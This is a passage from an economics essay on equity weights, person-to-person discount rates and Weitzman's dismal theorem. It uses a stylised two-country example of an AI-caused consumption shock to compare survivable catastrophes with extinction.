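Food shocks that work through prices also hit the poor hardest. *The Russia–Ukraine war disproportionately threatens the nutrition security of developing countries* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) models how the war's effects would spread through supply chains. In a mild scenario lasting nine months, the share of people who are undernourished rises from 15.55% to 18.32% in low-income countries and from 0.57% to 0.89% in high-income ones. In percentage points, the increase is more than eight times as large in the low-income countries. These are projections from early in the war, and they imply several times as many newly hungry people as the UN's food agency predicted at the time.

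It is harder to predict which countries a collapse of trade would hurt most. *International crop trade networks* (2019) finds that many Asian and African countries are among the most exposed to export bans that spread from one country to the next. But *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) lists the countries that import least relative to GDP, as a rough guide to which could manage alone. They include Sudan, Nigeria and Ethiopia as well as the United States and Russia.

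The most direct evidence on infrastructure loss suggests that the damage would not fall hardest on the poor. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models a worldwide loss of electricity, which could be caused by a coordinated cyberattack or by an extreme pandemic that kept people from work. In the model, factories stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and harvests fall. Food import losses are fairly even, at between a quarter and a half for most countries. Harvests fall furthest in countries that farm most intensively, because farmers who use little fertiliser are less affected when it runs out.

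However, the model doesn't include prices or incomes. Famines often happen because people can't get food that exists, as ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out, and after a global disaster richer countries might hoard food while poorer ones were priced out. Trade has usually protected countries from their own bad harvests. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) finds that the typical country lost about 30% of its crops in its worst year since 1961, but that worldwide falls of more than 5% are rare, so countries with bad harvests have nearly always been able to buy food from others.

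It is therefore reasonable to assume that Poor suffers a larger percentage loss than Rich from a shock that works through prices and jobs. The assumption is weaker for power grid failures, at least until people start bidding for the remaining food.

### Why fixed weights fail for large losses

Suppose an AI disaster kills nobody but permanently cuts consumption by 10% in Rich and 30% in Poor. Each person in Rich loses $4,000 a year and each person in Poor loses $2,400. The total loss is $13.6 trillion a year, $9.6 trillion of it in Poor. At γ = 2, with the usual weight of 25 on a dollar in Poor, the weighted loss is $4 trillion plus 25 times $9.6 trillion, or $244 trillion a year.

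This is too low, because a fixed weight is accurate only for small changes. Once a person in Poor is down to $5,600, another dollar has a weight of 51. Comparing total utility before and after the shock instead gives a loss of $347 trillion.

| Yearly loss | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | $13.6 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
| Weights fixed at incomes before the shock | $52 trillion | $244 trillion |
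| Exact | $61 trillion | $347 trillion |
| Weights fixed at incomes after the shock | $73 trillion | $495 trillion |

At γ = 2, if people lose a fraction x of their consumption, weights fixed beforehand understate the loss by a factor of 1/(1 − x). The factor is 1.4 for a loss of 30%, 2.5 for a loss of 60% and 10 for a loss of 90%. The usual method therefore understates losses most in the worst disasters.

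Weights can also change which of two disasters looks worse. If Rich lost 30% and Poor lost 10% instead, the unweighted loss would be larger, at $15.2 trillion, but the exact weighted loss at γ = 2 would be $106 trillion, less than a third of the $347 trillion in the original case. An analyst who adds up plain dollars would put more effort into preventing the disaster that hits Rich harder.

### Survivable shocks compared with extinction

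At γ = 2, a year of everyone's survival is worth $252.8 trillion unweighted and $560 trillion with weights. The shock is therefore 5% as bad as extinction unweighted and 62% as bad with weights. At γ = 1, it is 4% as bad unweighted and 7% as bad with weights.

| Assumption | Shock as a share of extinction, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.83 | 3% | 5% |
| γ = 1 | 4% | 7% |
| γ = 1.25 | 4% | 11% |
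| γ = 1.5 | 5% | 18% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 62% |
| γ = 2, every life equal | 5% | 29% |

These percentages affect how best to spend a limited safety budget. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another, at the same cost, would cut the chance of the shock by a full percentage point. Without weights, the extinction programme does more good at either value of γ. With weights, the shock programme does more than six times as much good at γ = 2, but the extinction programme does about 50% more good at γ = 1.

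In this example, weighting always moves the comparison towards the survivable disaster, because Poor bears most of the shock but accounts for a smaller part of the unweighted dollar value of survival. The jump to 62% has another cause, which is that at γ = 2 Jones's formula gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700. The shock leaves the four billion survivors in Poor with $5,600 each, so the formula treats them as slightly worse off than dead. Surviving the shock lowers each person's utility by 2.14 units a year, compared with 2 for dying.

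The result is stranger for a larger shock. If consumption fell by 41% in Poor and still by 10% in Rich, the planner would consider this as bad as the death of everyone in both countries. People in Poor would be living on about $4,700 a year, which is more than hundreds of millions of real people have. At γ = 1, consumption in Poor would have to fall by 99.7%, to about $23 a year, for the planner to consider the outcome as bad as everyone's death.

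Converting the shock into deaths also shows the problem. A planner who rates the shock at 62% of extinction would be indifferent between it and the random death of 3.1 billion of the five billion people, and hardly anyone would agree. At γ = 1.25 the equivalent is about 530 million deaths, which is still startling, but the loss from the shock is permanent and affects everyone.

The values of γ that best fit the evidence on what people in poorer countries pay for safety are 0.83 and 1.25. With these values, the shock is 5% to 11% as bad as extinction, compared with 3% to 4% without weights. This range seems a much safer conclusion than 62%. Equity weights raise the priority of survivable disasters, perhaps by a factor of two, but a deep recession in poor countries still counts as far less bad than human extinction.

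All these figures also hold only if the survivors never recover. If consumption returned to normal after ten years, a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year would judge the shock 11% as bad as extinction at γ = 2 and about 1% as bad at γ = 1. The speed of recovery in poor countries may therefore matter as much as the size of their initial losses.

### Lost lives and lost consumption

A real disaster would probably kill people and make the survivors poorer. In a 2021 article, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck account for both effects, whereas most earlier models of catastrophe included only lost consumption. They use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption, and find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth giving up 10% or more of annual consumption.

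The conversion works smoothly for one country with a known VSL. A 1% chance of death is as bad for a person in Rich as a permanent 5.7% fall in consumption, at γ = 2. For a person in Poor, the answer depends on whose value of life the planner uses:

| Value of a year of life in Poor | Fall in consumption as bad as a 1% chance of death |
|---|---|
| Jones's formula, γ = 2 | 0.4% |
| Same utility as in Rich, γ = 2 | 1.2% |
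| Jones's formula, γ = 1 | 4.3% |
| Proportional to income, γ = 2 | 5.7% |

This could change what a government does in an emergency. Imagine that an engineered virus would kill 1% of people in Poor unless the government closed businesses, which would permanently lower consumption by 5%. The closure would do 13 times as much harm as the virus on the first row's figures, but slightly less on the last row's, in which case the government should close businesses. Equity weights don't help with this decision, because the costs and benefits go to the same people.

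Martin and Pindyck also show that societies shouldn't judge each catastrophe separately, because the benefit of preventing one depends on which others remain. This is also true in the two-country example, where at γ = 2 a further 10% loss hurts a person in Poor 43% more if they have already lost 30%. A planner who ignores other possible losses when valuing an infrastructure programme will undervalue it.

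### Damage that falls on the poorest within a country

Averages for Rich and Poor hide differences inside each country, which usually matter more for losses than for gains. Suppose half the people in Poor consume $4,000 a year and the other half $12,000, and the country loses the same $9.6 trillion. If everyone loses 30%, the poorer half is left with $2,800. If everyone instead loses $2,400, as might happen if the price of rice rose and every family still bought the same amount, the poorer half is left with $1,600. The weighted loss in this second case is 60% larger at γ = 1 and 2.8 times as large at γ = 2.

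Francis Dennig and colleagues, including Fleurbaey, studied this problem for climate change in 2015. They took Nordhaus's regional model, RICE, and split each region's population into five income groups. They then varied how climate damage falls on those groups, from losses proportional to income to losses that are larger for poorer people. They found that this choice could affect the best carbon price as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discounting. If damage is proportional to income, future poor people are still likely to be richer than poor people today, which is a reason to leave the problem to them. If damage falls mainly on the poor, some future poor people may be worse off than poor people today.

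Van der Ploeg and colleagues separate the effect of inequality from the effect of growth in estimating the social cost of carbon. They put it at $125 per tonne of carbon dioxide when they ignore inequality among people alive at the same time. The estimate falls to $81 if that inequality declines, as past trends suggest, and rises to $213 if inequality grows. They find that accounting for inequality changes the estimate by about as much as accounting for rare economic disasters does.

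An AI disaster could do both at once. A person in Rich consumes five times as much as a person in Poor before the shock and 6.4 times as much afterwards. At γ = 2, a dollar in Poor, including a dollar of further damage, would then count 41 times as much as a dollar in Rich, up from 25 times before the shock.

### Discount rates from person to person

Spending today on protection benefits people later, so a planner has to compare a dollar today with a dollar after the disaster. Most analysts use one discount rate for everybody, but *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) starts from two particular people.

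Suppose person i gives up a dollar today, and t years later person j receives that dollar with a yearly return of r. Write Wᵢ and Wⱼ for the value the planner places on an extra dollar to each of them. The transfer is an improvement if e^(rt)·Wⱼ is greater than Wᵢ, so the lowest acceptable return, which is the discount rate from i to j, is

δᵢⱼ = (1/t) · ln(Wᵢ / Wⱼ)

Here δ is a discount rate, not a probability of catastrophe. For a planner who adds up utilities, W is marginal utility. If incomes in the two countries stay as they are for 50 years and γ = 2, the rate from a person in Rich to a person in Poor is −6.4% a year, so a dollar could shrink to 4 cents on the way and the transfer would still break even. From Poor to Rich the rate is +6.4%, so a dollar would have to grow to $25. Between two people in the same country, the rate is zero.

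These rates are just the equity weight of 25 spread over 50 years. Over a century, the same weight gives a rate of −3.2%. The formula combines growth, inequality and weights in a single number, and shows that a public project's discount rate depends on who pays and who benefits. Fleurbaey and Zuber average over all the payers, beneficiaries and possible futures. The rate is higher when the poor pay today and lower when the poor benefit later.

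Their most striking result is that the worst-off people in the worst scenarios dominate the calculation in the very long run, because differences in growth compound. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption grows by 2% a year and a 1% chance that it shrinks by 1% a year. At γ = 2, a dollar delivered in 100 years is worth 0.018 if the economy has grown and 7.4 if it has shrunk, compared with 1 today. Despite its 1% probability, the bad scenario accounts for 80% of the dollar's expected value after 100 years and 99.9% after 200.

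Disagreement about how much to discount has a similar effect. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) calculated the social cost of carbon implied by each person's attitudes to time and risk, for 79,273 people in 76 countries. The average was 5.6 times the figure for a person with average attitudes, because a patient minority gives heavy weight to distant damage that everyone else hardly counts.

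Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example very close to Rich and Poor. One group consumes five times as much as the other, and γ is 2. There is a 90% chance of steady growth and a 10% chance of none. If a project yields the same return in both cases, its discount rate is 2.1% over 50 years, 1.8% over 100 and 0.4% over 500. If it yields a return only in the bad case, the rate is zero at every horizon. Stored food, backup power and other disaster preparations are projects of the second kind. An analyst who discounts them at the ordinary rate treats their future users as if they had grown richer, but these projects are meant to help people who haven't.

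In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that a discount rate below zero may be justified, because climate policies do the most good in bad scenarios and the poorest people may be the most vulnerable. At −1%, it would be worth spending a dollar today to deliver 37 cents in a century. At the 1.4% Stern used, that dollar would have to return $4.02, and they calculate that at 2.7% it would have to return $14.36.

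The long-run result has two serious limits for AI. It assumes that every future person receives at least a small share of the project's return. If emergency food never gets past the capital city, hunger elsewhere doesn't lower the discount rate, however severe it is. The result may also take a very long time to apply. The approximation can generally be off by more than a percentage point for horizons of up to about 3,000 years, although in the example it is close within a few centuries. Most plans for an AI catastrophe look decades ahead, when ordinary scenarios still matter a lot.

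The result also holds only if some people survive the catastrophe. A project can't benefit people who don't exist, so extinction affects the calculation of future benefits only by making them less likely. A planner who relied on discount rates alone would therefore prepare for the worst disaster that leaves survivors.

Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that discounting is the wrong tool when a policy changes the probability of a catastrophe, because such a policy moves people between very different lives and may change how many people there are. They propose a "social value of risk reduction", similar to a VSL, which compares total welfare with and without the catastrophe. If the same people live in both scenarios and the scenarios differ only slightly, this value reduces to a sum of discounted dollars. A 30% loss in Poor is too large for that simplification, for the same reason that fixed weights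 fail.

Whether the worst scenarios dominate also depends on the theory of fairness. In another of their examples, the economy either grows for ever or shrinks for ever at the same rate. A planner who adds up utilities gets a negative discount rate in the long run, but one who uses Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent can get a positive rate if many generations are still to come. People living a century into the decline are poor, but they are better off than everyone who comes after them, so the second planner gives them less priority.

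### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that, under some assumptions, terrible outcomes carry so much weight that the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. In that case, he concluded, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to pass a little more on. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe this result, known as the dismal theorem, as implying an infinitely negative discount rate.

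The argument depends on a probability distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster halves consumption, a 0.5% chance that it leaves only a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it leaves an eighth, and so on. At γ = 2, marginal utility quadruples each time consumption halves. The first case adds 0.04 to the expected value of a dollar, the second 0.08 and the third 0.16. Each case adds twice as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. If each case were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the sum would be about 0.07.

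Weitzman thought fat tails were realistic for climate change because a limited record of past temperatures can't rule out extreme warming. The record for AI catastrophes is even shorter, so his argument seems to apply even more strongly to them.

Critics have concentrated on what happens as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit. Pindyck pointed out that if marginal utility has an upper limit, society should pay only a finite amount, and a fat tail need not justify spending more than a thin one. Both objections seem right. Nobody could survive on one ten-thousandth of today's income, and we have no observations of how much a dollar would be worth at that level.

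Weitzman anticipated part of this. He noted that something like the value of a statistical life could limit the loss, since a disaster can hardly be worse for a person than death, but warned that the answer would then depend heavily on that value. The two-country example supports his warning. If the planner never counts a survivor's loss as greater than the loss from dying, the loss from the shock at γ = 2 falls from 62% to 58% of the loss from extinction. The limit lowers the figure only slightly because Jones's formula already makes death in Poor such a small loss. Raising the value of a year of life in Poor to the level in Rich lowers the figure to 29%, and the limit then has no effect.
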